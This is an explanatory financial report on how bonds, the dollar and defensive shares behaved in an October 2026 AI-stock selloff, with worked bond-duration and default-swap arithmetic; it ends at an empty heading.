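# How bonds, the dollar and defensive shares moved in the October 2026 AI selloff, and whether they previewed an AI bust

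## How bonds, the dollar and defensive shares usually behave when stocks fall

In mid-October 2026, shares tied to artificial intelligence (AI) fell sharply just as new figures put US inflation at 3.7%. The yield on 10-year US government bonds still fell, from 5.31% on 5 October to 5.09% on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026). The dollar lost the buyers it usually attracts when investors are frightened, as ActionForex's *AI Credit Fears Eclipse Hot CPI as Treasury Yields Reverse* (2026) noted, and many shares outside technology rose. Some bank strategists and reporters concluded that October had previewed how markets would behave if the AI boom ended, a claim this report calls the rehearsal reading.

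Judging that claim requires knowing what these markets normally do when shares fall. The usual response of bonds has changed at least once in living memory.

### Why a bond's price rises when its yield falls

A US government bond, or Treasury, is a loan on fixed terms. The buyer pays the face value, say $1,000, collects an interest payment (the coupon) every six months and gets the $1,000 back at the end. Because those payments are fixed, the bond's price changes when interest rates elsewhere move.

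Bond prices rise when market interest rates fall, as an example in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* shows. An investor pays $1,000 for a 10-year Treasury with a 3% coupon, and a year later new bonds pay only 2%. The old bond's price rises to $1,082 because it pays more than new ones. Someone who buys it at that price and holds it to maturity earns 2% a year, which is the bond's yield. If market rates had risen to 4% instead, the price would have fallen to $925. "Bonds rallied" and "yields fell" therefore describe the same event. The government guarantees a Treasury's payments but not its price, so a Treasury can be free of default risk and still lose its owner money.

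Modified duration measures how far the price moves: it is the approximate percentage change in price for a one-percentage-point change in yield. For a 10-year bond that sells at par (at its face value) and pays twice a year, the formula is:

modified duration = [1 − (1 + y/2)^−20] / y

where y is the yield. At a yield of 5.24% this comes to about 7.7. Suppose the yield then falls to 5.09%, a drop of 15 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). The price rises by about 7.7 × 0.15%, or 1.2%, which is a little under $12 on a $1,000 bond. Discounting every payment afresh at 5.09% gives practically the same answer. The shortcut gets worse for big moves, as the SEC's own example shows: a one-point fall in rates added $82 and a one-point rise took away only $75.

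A gain of 1.2% is less than three months' interest on such a bond. In a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, it would offset a fall of about 0.8% in the shares. Yield moves of this size are more useful as evidence of what investors expect than as protection against a crash.

### What goes into a 10-year yield

Someone with money to lend for ten years can buy a 10-year bond, or can lend for a short period and keep renewing the loan. The FRED Blog, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines the term premium as the difference between the returns an investor expects from the two routes. It is the extra pay for locking money up. That gives a simple identity:

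10-year yield = average short-term rate expected over ten years + term premium

The Federal Reserve (2024) makes the same split using the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank steers. It says the split is useful because policymakers might respond differently to a rise in yields depending on which part had moved.

Growth affects the ten-year yield mainly through expected short rates. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) tends to cut rates in a slump, so a weaker growth outlook lowers the average short rate that investors expect. The effect is limited because the average covers a whole decade. If investors come to expect the short rate to be one percentage point lower for two years and unchanged for the other eight, the average falls by only 20 basis points.

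Inflation affects both parts of a bond's yield. If expected inflation rises, the Fed will probably keep rates higher. Greater uncertainty about inflation raises the term premium, because the coupons are fixed in dollars and the bondholder bears the risk. The Federal Reserve (2026) splits rates nine to ten years ahead more finely, into expected inflation, inflation risk, expected real (after-inflation) short rates and a remainder.

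The supply of bonds affects yields through the term premium. If the Treasury has more debt to sell, it must offer investors higher yields to buy it. In late October, Marketplace's *Treasury interest rates are up because they're looking risky* (2026) reported that some investors feared the government would sell so many bonds to finance the national debt that the bonds they already held would lose value.

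Nobody can observe expected short rates or the term premium directly. Economists estimate expected short rates with a model and attribute much of what is left to the term premium, so the estimates vary by model. The 10-year yield rose from about 4.3% early in 2026 to more than 5.3% at its October high, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three model estimates of that rise. Expected short rates accounted for much of it in all three, but the role of the term premium differed, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Any claim that the term premium fell in a given week is therefore an estimate, and is less reliable than the yield itself.

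### Two regimes for shares and bonds

When share prices fall, bond prices may rise or fall, depending on what investors fear. If they fear a slump, they also expect lower inflation and lower short-term interest rates, so bond prices rise. If they fear inflation and a central bank that will raise rates to stop it, bonds fall along with shares. Economists summarise this with the stock–bond correlation, which is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

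NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills*, a table by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, shows both and covers 1928 to 2018. The finance blog A Wealth of Common Sense gives his figures for 2022. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies.

| Year | S&P 500, with dividends | 10-year Treasury, with coupons |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | −8.24% | −5.01% |
| 1974 | −25.90% | +1.99% |
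| 2000 | −9.03% | +16.66% |
| 2001 | −11.85% | +5.57% |
| 2002 | −21.97% | +15.12% |
| 2008 | −36.55% | +20.10% |
| 2022 | −18.0% | −17.8% |

The closest thing to a precedent for an AI bust is the period from 2000 to 2002, when a boom in internet shares collapsed. Treasuries made money in all three years. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, also describes a flight to quality in that period, but says it affected yields much less than the one in 2008.

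Over the whole table, shares lost money in 25 calendar years, and the 10-year bond lost money in only four of those (in 2018 by just 0.02%). This somewhat overstates the protection bonds gave, because the returns include coupons, which can hide a falling price. In 1974 the bond returned 2%, far less than the 7.78% return on three-month Treasury bills.

Stocks and bonds fell together in 2022. Cambridge Associates' *Decades of Data* attributes this to surging inflation, tighter central bank policy and slowing growth. It records a rise of 236 basis points in the 10-year yield that year, the largest on record, and says that because yields started low, bonds paid little interest to offset the capital losses. A bond bought at a yield of 5.24% offers more protection, because its yield would have to rise by about three-quarters of a percentage point over a year to wipe out that year's interest.

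### What flips the sign

The best-known explanation of the switch between regimes is that it depends on whether inflation is high in good times or bad. Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2020), in *Macroeconomic Drivers of Bond and Equity Risks*, first searched US data from 1979 to 2011, without using bond or share prices, for a break in the relation between inflation and the output gap (how far output is from its normal level). They found one in the second quarter of 2001. Before it, inflation tended to be high when the economy was weak (a correlation of −0.28); after it, inflation tended to be high when the economy was strong (0.65).

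Higher inflation lowers bond prices and higher output raises share prices, so the stock–bond correlation should have changed sign in the opposite direction at about the same date. It did, going from 0.21 to −0.64. The economists then built a model of the economy and fitted it to the macroeconomic data alone. It produced correlations of 0.50 for the earlier period and −0.66 for the later one. Both have the right sign and the post-2001 figure is nearly the right size, but the model makes bonds look much riskier in the 1980s and 1990s than they were.

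Fear then magnifies whichever pattern is in place. In the model, people judge their spending against the standard they have grown used to, and a recession that pushes them close to it makes them less willing to bear risk. In simplified form, the extra return they demand for holding a bond is:

bond risk premium ≈ −γ × Cov(consumption, real interest rate + current and expected inflation)

Here γ (gamma) is investors' aversion to risk and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two things rise and fall together. If interest rates and inflation fall in bad times, the covariance is positive and the premium is negative, meaning investors accept a lower return because the bond works as insurance. When fear increases, γ rises, which lowers the premium further and raises the bond's price. If inflation rises in bad times, the covariance is negative and the premium is positive, so more fear pushes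 bonds down along with shares. In the model, the joint movement of bonds and shares would have been about 30% smaller if the premium on bonds had stayed constant, and 70% smaller if the premium on shares had.

The term "safe haven" therefore needs care. It usually means an asset that frightened investors buy and whose price tends to rise when they do. *Bond-Stock Comovements*, a review of the field by Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2026), similarly defines a safe asset as one whose price rises, or at least does not fall, when shares drop because investors have become more averse to risk or expect more of it. Long-term Treasuries meet that definition only in some decades. In the others, investors flee to short-term assets instead.

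The same review complicates the standard story about 2022. Its authors measure how bonds respond to shares from day to day, using the slope β in this regression:

daily bond return = α + β × daily share return + error

Averaged over three years at a time, β was positive in the late twentieth century and negative after about 2000. It stayed negative through 2021 and 2022, during the worst inflation in forty years, and turned positive only in 2023–25. Part of the delay comes from the averaging. But two markets can also both lose money over a year while still tending to move in opposite directions on a typical day. Yearly returns and daily slopes measure different things, and an episode of a week or two, like the one in October 2026, is weak evidence about either.

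*Back to the 1980s or Not?* (Pflueger, 2025) offers a reason why high inflation did not immediately make bonds and shares fall together. In its model, they do so only if supply shocks, such as jumps in the price of oil, are volatile and the central bank also puts heavy weight on fighting inflation. If the Fed responds to an oil shock with steep rate rises, a recession follows, and shares and bonds both fall. If it holds its rate steady, inflation still hurts long-term bonds, but the real cost of borrowing falls, which supports the economy and share prices. On this account, investors in 2021 and 2022 expected a measured Fed and a soft landing, and changed their minds after repeated rate rises of 75 basis points. "Inflation fear" therefore refers to both inflation and the central bank's expected response to it.

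Both conditions seemed to be present in the autumn of 2026. *When Bonds Move with Stocks* (Pflueger, 2026) marks the Iran war on the same chart as the supply shock from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Irish Times reported on 15 October that the September inflation figure had strengthened expectations that the Fed would act (*Asian stocks sell off as AI trades crumble*, 2026). Going by 2022, an investor would have had good reason to expect bonds to fall with AI shares.

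### The dollar

The dollar index measures the US dollar against a weighted basket of six currencies: the euro, the yen, the pound, the Canadian dollar, the Swedish krona and the Swiss franc. The euro makes up about 58% of the basket, so a 1% rise in the euro lowers the index by nearly 0.6% if the other currencies hold steady. The basket excludes China's and Mexico's currencies. It includes the yen and the franc, which investors often treat as havens too, so the index can fall even when investors are moving their money to safety.

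In past panics, including autumn 2008 and March 2020, the dollar index mostly rose. One reason is that investors want Treasuries, and foreign buyers generally need dollars to pay for them. The convenience yield on Treasuries, roughly the interest investors give up to hold something so safe and easy to sell, tends to grow when they are afraid. Another reason is that companies and banks worldwide borrow in dollars, and when lenders turn cautious, the borrowers rush to get dollars to repay them.

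Lower US yields tend to push the dollar down, because dollar deposits and bonds then earn less. In most panics the rush for safety has pushed it up by more, but this isn't guaranteed, especially when the trouble starts in American shares that foreigners own in large amounts.

### Defensive shares, and why Exxon is not one

A defensive share is a share in a company whose sales depend little on the economy. People keep buying medicine and groceries in a recession, so drug makers and supermarkets are the usual examples. Investors often measure how defensive a share is by its beta, a slope like the one above, but of the share's return on the whole market's. A share with a beta of 0.5 would typically fall by 5% when the market falls by 10%.

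Defensive shares usually still fall when the market does, but by less, so one that rises while the market falls needs further explanation. The company may have had good news of its own, or investors may be rotating, which means selling one group of shares and buying another instead of leaving the stock market. Rotation can make an index fall even when most of its companies gain, because the main indices weight companies by market value. If AI shares made up 40% of an index and fell by 5% while everything else rose by 1%, the index would lose 1.4%.

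When AI shares drive the index, a company can look defensive just because it has little to do with AI, even if an ordinary recession would hurt it badly. Exxon, which rose in the October selloff, is an example. Its profits depend on the price of crude, and demand for crude weakens when factories slow down and people travel less. Oil shares did well in 2022, when energy was scarce and inflation was high, which makes them a hedge against a supply shock. But in deep recessions they have tended to fall along with everything else. Exxon would have been an odd purchase for investors who mainly feared that an AI bust would drag down the whole economy.

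## Earlier AI scares and the bond market up to 7 October 2026

AI shares had fallen suddenly several times before October 2026. When they did, the 10-year yield often fell slightly, and sometimes most other shares rose. The seven months after the US–Iran war began at the end of February 2026 were harder for investors, because much of the news that hurt shares also hurt bonds.

### What investors feared in each AI scare

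On 27 January 2025 the chip designer Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, in one day. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. If good models needed fewer chips, chip companies were worth less. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell 3.1%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large and mostly older companies, rose 0.7%, and shares in makers of medicines and household goods did well. The 10-year yield fell by about 10 basis points, to 4.53%. The dollar index hardly moved, while the yen and the Swiss franc gained.

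On 23 February 2026 investors had nearly the opposite worry, that AI would work so well it would wreck the economy. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, had published an essay imagining a 2028 in which companies replace office workers with software and people who lose good salaries stop spending. The essay drew more than 20 million views although it contained little that was new, according to FXStreet's *The day Substack moved the S&P tape*. Software, payments and delivery companies fell. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, after the AI company Anthropic suggested that its Claude model could modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language. The S&P 500 lost 1%, and the Dow and small companies fell further, so older industries gave investors no protection.

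Treasuries gained that day. The 10-year yield fell from 4.08% on Friday to 4.03% on Monday in the Federal Reserve's daily series, which YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026) reproduces. FXStreet took this as a sign that bond investors expected AI to lower inflation. That fits the essay, because mass layoffs would weaken wages and spending. But the fall in the yield was small compared with those of eight and nine basis points on 5 and 12 February in the same series. Investors were also reacting to the end of President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, which the Supreme Court had struck down, and the 15% levy that replaced them. The dollar ended the day unchanged, and gold rose above $5,200 an ounce.

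By the summer investors were worrying about chips again. The Nasdaq set a record in June and then slid, and on 28 July it was briefly 9.3% below that record (Choe, 2026, *Wall Street's flip from AI to less-loved stocks accelerates*, Associated Press). Micron, a memory-chip maker whose shares had more than tripled since January, fell 8.9%. South Korea's Kospi index, which is heavily weighted towards the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, lost 10.8%. Investors feared that the big buyers of memory would cut back if AI earned less than its promoters had promised, and that cheap Chinese models would need less memory. A Morningstar analyst also pointed to China's progress in making chip equipment.

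Most US shares rose anyway. The Dow gained 1% and the S&P 500 0.2%. Coca-Cola rose 5% and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams 8.3%, but both had just reported better profits than analysts expected, so their gains did not come only from investors leaving chip shares. The 10-year yield fell from 4.65% to 4.60%. Choe attributes the fall to a weak reading of consumer confidence and a 4.4% drop in the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, although the move resembled February's. Traders also trimmed the odds of a Fed rate increase the next day from more than 36% to 31.5%, partly because oil was cheaper. Yields would probably have fallen that day whatever happened to Micron.

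A few days later Goldman Sachs' Peter Oppenheimer pointed out how far the rotation had gone. *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that an equal-weight version of the S&P 500 had beaten the ordinary index by more than 7.3%, for the first time since 2009. AI shares were also moving differently from one another, with Microsoft jumping 17% in one day that week.

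The split among AI companies was clearest on Monday 14 September. Over the weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of AI models after alarming demonstrations of their hacking abilities, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had quickly agreed. By late morning the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down almost 6% and Nvidia more than 3%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Among the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that own the largest cloud and data-center businesses, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%.

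Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the split arose because Nvidia's revenue comes from hyperscalers' spending. If progress slows, hyperscalers can stop building data centers and keep using the ones they have, so their spending drops while their revenue keeps growing. Amazon had done something similar when it stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no lab had announced a halt to training.

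Bonds did not protect investors on 14 September. The 10-year yield touched 5% that morning, when Brent was above $108 a barrel and investors expected the Fed to raise rates within days.

The earlier AI scares were of two kinds, and the difference matters for judging whether October was a rehearsal for an AI bust. If AI destroys office jobs on a large scale, chipmakers may prosper while retailers, lenders and software firms suffer, and weak spending pulls interest rates down. If AI investment proves unprofitable, chipmakers and their lenders suffer first, and a business such as a paint company is hardly affected unless the lost investment slows the whole economy. In January 2025 and July 2026, investors worried about chip demand bought shares in other industries. In February 2026, investors worried about jobs sold such shares, so only the chip scares are a precedent for October's rotation.

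These episodes are all weak precedents for bonds. A five-basis-point fall in yield raises the price of a 10-year bond by only about 0.4%, and oil or tariffs were moving the market on most of these days.

### How the war tied bonds and shares to oil

The 10-year yield closed at 3.97% on 27 February, its low for the year, according to the data page *10Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026). By 19 May it had reached 4.67%.

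War in the Gulf threatened oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and the price of crude rose. Higher oil prices make fuel, transport and many manufactured goods more expensive, so investors expected more inflation and higher Fed rates, and the 10-year yield rose. Shares fall when yields rise because investors value a company by its future profits, and a profit years away is worth less today when a safe bond pays more. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now at an interest rate of 4%, but about $60 at 5.3%. Shares in companies whose profits lie far in the future, as many AI companies' do, should fall most.

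Investors came to expect higher interest rates only gradually. In early April, with crude prices near their 2022 highs, they expected the Fed to leave rates alone all year, according to Trading Economics' *US 10-Year Treasury Note Hovers Around 4%* (2026). Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had said that officials might need to respond to the war, but not yet. By mid-May the strait was still closed, and new price figures showed energy costs feeding into US inflation. Traders put the chance of a rate increase before the end of 2026 above 50%, according to Trading Economics' *US 10-Year Yield Edges Lower* (2026). The Fed raised rates in September, for the first time since 2023.

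The Treasury surprised investors one Wednesday during the war by announcing that it would buy back more of its long-term debt to bring yields down. Yields dipped, but they jumped again on Thursday as oil rose, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened still larger purchases. The Dow fell 1.3% and the S&P 500 fell 0.9% that day, according to CME Group, while the dollar was nearly flat. Besides higher yields, poor results from Walmart and losses in Home Depot pulled shares down.

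By late September good economic news could hurt shares too. On 23 September a surprisingly strong economic report raised worries about inflation, and pressure from the bond market reached a new level, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026). A week later the Dow fell 0.9% for much the same reason, and the S&P 500 finished its third losing month in four, according to Altoona Mirror's *Most US stocks fall after bond market ups pressure* (2026). Shares and bonds fell together in those weeks, as they tend to in an inflation scare.

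Over longer stretches the link between yields and shares was much looser. The S&P 500 rose 5%, from 7,429 on 28 July to 7,802 on 7 October, while the 10-year yield rose by about 0.7 percentage points. Profit growth explains why shares rose anyway. Vlad Barbalat, the chief investment officer of Liberty Mutual Group, said in Reuters' *Shares slip as oil spikes and bond bashing rumbles on* (2026) that the index had returned roughly 15% in 2026 although its price had fallen from about 22 times expected earnings to about 19, which implies that expected earnings had grown by about a third. Even so, the shares of more than a third of the companies in the index were down for the year. Higher yields were making each dollar of profit less valuable, but a narrow group of companies increased their profits enough to outweigh this in the index.

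### The peak of 7 October

The 10-year Treasury yield rose more in the third quarter of 2026 than in any other quarter this century, according to Reuters' *Yields fall after US 10-year hits highest since 2002* (2026). On 1 October it touched 5.34%, its highest since April 2002. *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002* (Conlon and Bhaimiya, 2026) reported that the yield was 5.35% on 7 October, before a scheduled sale of $39 billion of 10-year notes, and that it had risen 60 basis points since the end of July, while US crude had risen 20%.

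Reports of the yield's exact peak differ by less than one basis point: Reuters has 5.36%, some others have 5.365%, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs* (2026) has 5.368%. Data providers collect slightly different quotes, so the third decimal place means little, and all the reports put the yield at its highest since 2002. The official daily figure can't show which peak is right, because the Treasury uses quotes taken at about 3:30 p.m., according to U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026). By then investors had bought the new notes eagerly and yields had eased. The 10-year settled near 5.29%.

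A 10-year note bought at the February low in yields would have lost about a tenth of its price by that peak, far more than the interest it paid in the meantime.

Oil cannot explain all of the rise in the yield. Brent was above $108 when the yield touched 5% in mid-September. On 7 October, when the yield peaked more than a third of a percentage point higher, Brent fell to about $100. Besides energy, Reuters cited the boom in AI and data centers, which had raised expectations for growth and for where short-term rates would eventually settle. Lichtenberg recounts that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in May that bonds issued by hyperscalers were pushing up medium-term yields, while heavy Treasury supply and weaker Fed demand raised the longest-term ones. On 7 October, newspapers reported that Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle were seeking large sums to buy AI chips,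 including $50 billion for Broadcom.

None of these accounts measures how much of the rise came from AI, but they mean that the peak yield already reflected some optimism about AI, along with fear of inflation and government deficits.

High yields also supported the dollar. The dollar index was about 102.3, near an 18-month peak, and the euro had fallen below $1.12. Some of this was due to trouble in Europe, where investors were selling French government bonds and high energy prices do more damage because the continent imports so much of its energy.

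### What investors owned, and what they expected to go wrong

In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, the risk named most often in August was an AI bubble (32%), followed by a disorderly rise in bond yields (27%), according to 许's *美银全球基金经理调查*. In September the yield risk ranked first, at 33%, according to *美银9月全球基金经理调查* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Nearly seven in ten managers doubted that the Treasury's buybacks could bring yields down. Asked where a systemic credit crisis would most likely start, 42% chose the hyperscalers' spending on AI, but 79% expected no hyperscaler to cut that spending in 2026.

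Their holdings were consistent with this. A fund manager is overweight an asset when the fund holds more of it than its benchmark does, and underweight when it holds less. In September, managers who were underweight bonds outnumbered those who were overweight by 48 percentage points, and bond allocations were at their lowest since May 2022. 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026) reported that in the October survey, which ran from the 2nd to the 8th, managers who were overweight technology shares outnumbered those who were underweight by 37 points, up from 30 and the most since August 2020. The managers again named semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade, meaning the one that too many investors already held. Asked about 2027, 45% expected an AI bubble and 42% did not.

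The October survey only partly supports the view that everyone owned AI and was betting against bonds. Pessimism about bonds had dropped to its lowest since May 2025, according to 金融界's *美银调查：超配科技股的基金经理比例升至37%* (2026). About 37% of managers said that a 10-year yield of 6% would make them move money from shares into bonds, and about 19% said they had already begun to adjust their holdings. With yields above 5%, some investors were evidently starting to find bonds cheap before the AI selloff.

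Being underweight bonds is also a much milder position than being short. A short seller borrows bonds and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, and a sudden price rise can force the seller to buy at once to limit the loss. An underweight manager owns fewer bonds than the benchmark and doesn't have to buy if prices rise, though the fund will lag the benchmark. The survey is good evidence that many funds had room to buy Treasuries, but it cannot show how many investors would be forced to.

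In early October Bank of America's equity derivatives team argued that the AI trade and the Treasury market depended on each other, according to a summary by 鲍, *美银：“AI交易”是当前美债市场“最后一道防线”*. The team wanted to explain why shares were calm while bonds were in turmoil. In late September the Treasury had auctioned five-year notes at a yield of 5.033%, the first above 5% since 2007, with the weakest demand since 2018. Yet the Nasdaq had gained more than 3% in a week because Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, was popular.

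The team argued that hopes for AI worked like a put option, a contract that pays its owner when prices fall. Investors were so afraid of missing the boom that they bought every dip, which limited each fall, and gave little attention to bad news about bonds. High yields alone would not necessarily end this pattern. During the internet boom of the 1990s, share prices kept climbing even though long-term yields rose by 200 basis points and the Fed raised rates by 100.

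The team worried that damage would spread from AI to bonds. Trump and Elon Musk had both said that the United States could grow its way out of $40 trillion of government debt, and AI was the main reason to think it might. If investors lost faith in AI, they would expect slower growth, and the debt would look harder to carry. The trouble in the bond market would then get worse and spread to everything else.

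This is close to a prediction that Treasuries would not protect investors in an AI bust. Slower growth should raise the term premium by making government debt riskier, but it should also lower the short-term rates that investors expect. The team expected the first effect to be stronger, though it called the danger fairly distant because company profits were strong and share valuations had become less stretched. It still favoured options that would pay off if the Nasdaq rose, and recommended options on a fund of long-term Treasuries as a hedge against a further rise in yields.

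## 8 to 16 October 2026: what each market did

The AI selloff began on 8 October, the day after the 10-year yield peaked, and most of the losses came in the following week. Between the closes of 9 and 16 October, the Nasdaq-100, which holds 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5%, from 30,883 to 29,188. The 10-year yield fell by 15 basis points over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026). However, much of the fall in AI shares, yields and the dollar happened on different days.

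| Date | Trigger | Nasdaq-100, or Composite where stated | 10-year yield | Dollar index | Brent crude and gold | Odds of a Fed rate rise in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 Oct (Thu–Fri) | Report of lower revenue at OpenAI | 30,883 on Friday | 5.24% on Friday | about 102.2 on Friday | Brent near $100 on the 7th | – |
| 12–13 Oct (Mon–Tue) | Chip shares fall over a Chinese memory rival | Composite −0.6% over two days | just under 5.17% | weaker on Tuesday | Brent about $105.60; gold steady | 22% |
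| 14 Oct (Wed) | September inflation; CoreWeave's shares and bonds plunge | Composite −1.9% | above 5.32%, then back to about flat | up | Brent $106.06 | nearly 35% |
| 15 Oct (Thu) | Rout in South Korea | about 29,936; Composite +0.1% | about 5.09% | about 102.0 | – | – |
| 16 Oct (Fri) | Fear over AI financing; oil jumps | 29,188 (−2.5%) | 5.09% | 101.77 in the morning | oil up sharply | about 13% |

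Several closing levels were calculated from a later day's percentage change. The Treasury market was closed on Monday 12 October for Columbus Day while the stock exchanges stayed open, so bond investors had one fewer day to react.

### OpenAI's revenue and a Chinese memory chip

On 8 October a news report put OpenAI's annualized revenue about $20 billion below the figure investors had been relying on. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the gap comes to about $1.7 billion a month. The earlier figure was too high, and OpenAI had not lost that money. But OpenAI rents huge amounts of computing power on long contracts, often from companies that borrowed to build the data centers, so those companies' lenders also depend on its revenue.

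The market strategist Spivak (2026) noted in *Bonds Rally Ignores Oil as AI Stocks Stumble. Is That a Signal?* that Treasuries jumped after the report. Shares as a whole barely reacted. The S&P 500 ended that Friday at 7,812, slightly above its close on the day before the report.

Chip shares then sold off on 12 and 13 October. According to Spivak, Tuesday's slide started in South Korea, where investors had read that the Chinese company CXMT would have a competing memory product for servers ready by December. A new supplier would hurt Samsung and SK Hynix, but it would also make data centers cheaper to build, so the report was poor evidence that the AI boom was ending. Investors in the wider market treated it as a problem for chipmakers, and the S&P 500 lost six points over the two days, less than a tenth of a percent.

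Bonds moved more than that. The 10-year yield had been 5.24% on Friday and was just under 5.17% on Wednesday morning, before the inflation figures came out. Cheaper oil was not the reason, since Brent had risen by more than 5% since 7 October. For most of the war, dearer oil had meant higher yields. Gold also held steady, although a similar rise in oil would have pushed it down not long before. (Gold pays no interest, so it becomes less attractive when investors expect interest rates to rise.)

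Nearly half of the week's fall in the 10-year yield came before the inflation report. This share is approximate because it is based on comparing the Treasury's official daily figure with a live market quote.

### The inflation report of 14 October

US consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, up from 3.4% in August. Core prices, which exclude food and energy, rose 2.6%, up from 2.4%. In September alone, overall prices rose 0.6% and core prices rose 0.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CONSUMER PRICE INDEX* (2026). Gasoline rose 9.1% and accounted for more than half of that month's overall increase, as the war in Iran continued to disrupt energy supplies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. inflation accelerates to 3.7 pct in September as gasoline prices surge* (2026).

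The inflation surprise was small, and which figures were surprising depends on the forecast. Xinhua reports that economists had expected an annual rate of 3.6%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Rises to 3.7% in September* (2026) reports that the monthly rise matched the Reuters poll and only the annual figures exceeded it. Before the release, Spivak correctly gave the expected annual rate as 3.7%, but had core inflation at 2.5% for the year and 0.2% for the month. Each miss was a tenth of a percentage point. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 95% margin of error on a one-month change in its overall index at 0.08 points.

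Some economists were more concerned by the details than by the headline figure. Tiffany Wilding of the bond manager PIMCO told Xinhua that the pickup in housing inflation was particularly concerning. Shelter costs had risen 0.4%, after 0.3% in August. Part of the pickup came from hotels and other temporary lodging, where prices jumped 2.0%. Tenants' rents rose 0.2%, the same as in August.

Treasuries sold off sharply on the morning of 14 October. The 10-year yield rose from under 5.17% to above 5.32%, according to the Daily Herald's *US stocks drop to their worst day since July as inflation worsens* (2026). Yields on shorter-term Treasuries rose by more. Buyers then returned, and bonds recovered much of their loss during the session, according to *Treasuries Show Significant Recovery From Early Slump* (2026). The 10-year yield ended the day about where it had started.

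Traders raised the odds of a Fed rate increase at the meeting of 27–28 October from 22% to nearly 35%. These odds come from futures contracts on the federal funds rate. The Fed had no meeting scheduled for November, so the November contract shows the average rate that traders expect after the October decision. If the only choices are no change and a rise of a quarter of a point, then:

odds of a rise = (expected rate after the meeting − current rate) / 0.25

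A 22% chance of a quarter-point rise equals an expected rise of 5.5 basis points, and a 35% chance equals 8.75. The inflation report therefore added only about three basis points to the rate traders expected after the October meeting, while the 10-year yield jumped by 15. Investors must also have raised their rate expectations for later meetings, or demanded higher yields to compensate for the risk of inflation, and then largely changed their minds within hours.

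Shares did not recover in the same way. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% to 7,719, its worst day since July and its fifth loss in the six sessions since its record high. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.9% and the Dow only 0.1%. AI companies pulled the S&P 500 down the most, but the Russell 2000, which tracks smaller companies, also lost 1.9%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). Few small companies have much to do with AI, but many rely on loans whose interest rates follow the Fed's, so fear of a rate increase probably caused some of Wednesday's selling. That fear was also connected to the fear about AI, because higher rates could slow the construction of data centers.

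### CoreWeave's shares, bonds and default swaps

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, was among the companies most exposed to higher borrowing costs. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy AI chips, then rent out their computing power. On 14 October, CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15%, the yield on its bonds rose above 15%, and the cost of insuring its debt implied about a 63% chance that it would default within five years.

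The 15% yield on CoreWeave's debt was roughly what new lenders would have demanded, not the rate the company paid on its existing debt. The yield matters because a neocloud needs new loans to expand and to repay old ones as they fall due. Investors worried that data-center operators would not become profitable in time to pay their debts, according to *U.S. dollar heads for weekly fall as investors gauge AI selloff impact* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg.

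The 63% comes from credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a premium every year, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. In its simplest form the price is:

yearly premium ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the debt that lenders would lose

A 63% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years works out to a default risk of about 18% a year, because the chance of surviving all five years is then 0.82⁵, or about 37%. Traders conventionally assume that lenders would lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default. On that assumption, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost roughly 11% of the insured amount each year (0.18 × 0.6).

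The implied odds depend heavily on the assumed recovery. If lenders expected to get back only 20 cents on the dollar, the same premium would imply a default risk of 13.5% a year, or about 52% over five years. Sellers of default insurance also want extra pay for bearing risk, so the implied odds tend to be higher than investors' actual estimate of default. Even after allowing for a lower recovery and this extra pay, CoreWeave's lenders clearly saw default as a serious possibility. Its bonds yielded about ten percentage points more than Treasuries, which is consistent with the price of its swaps.

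CoreWeave's plunge and the inflation report both came on Wednesday, so there is no clean way to divide the day's losses in AI shares between them. The day's moves in Treasuries are a partial guide. In the morning, shares and bonds both fell, as in an inflation scare. Later, bond prices recovered while AI shares stayed down, which fits worry about AI companies' debts better than worry about inflation.

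### Thursday and Friday

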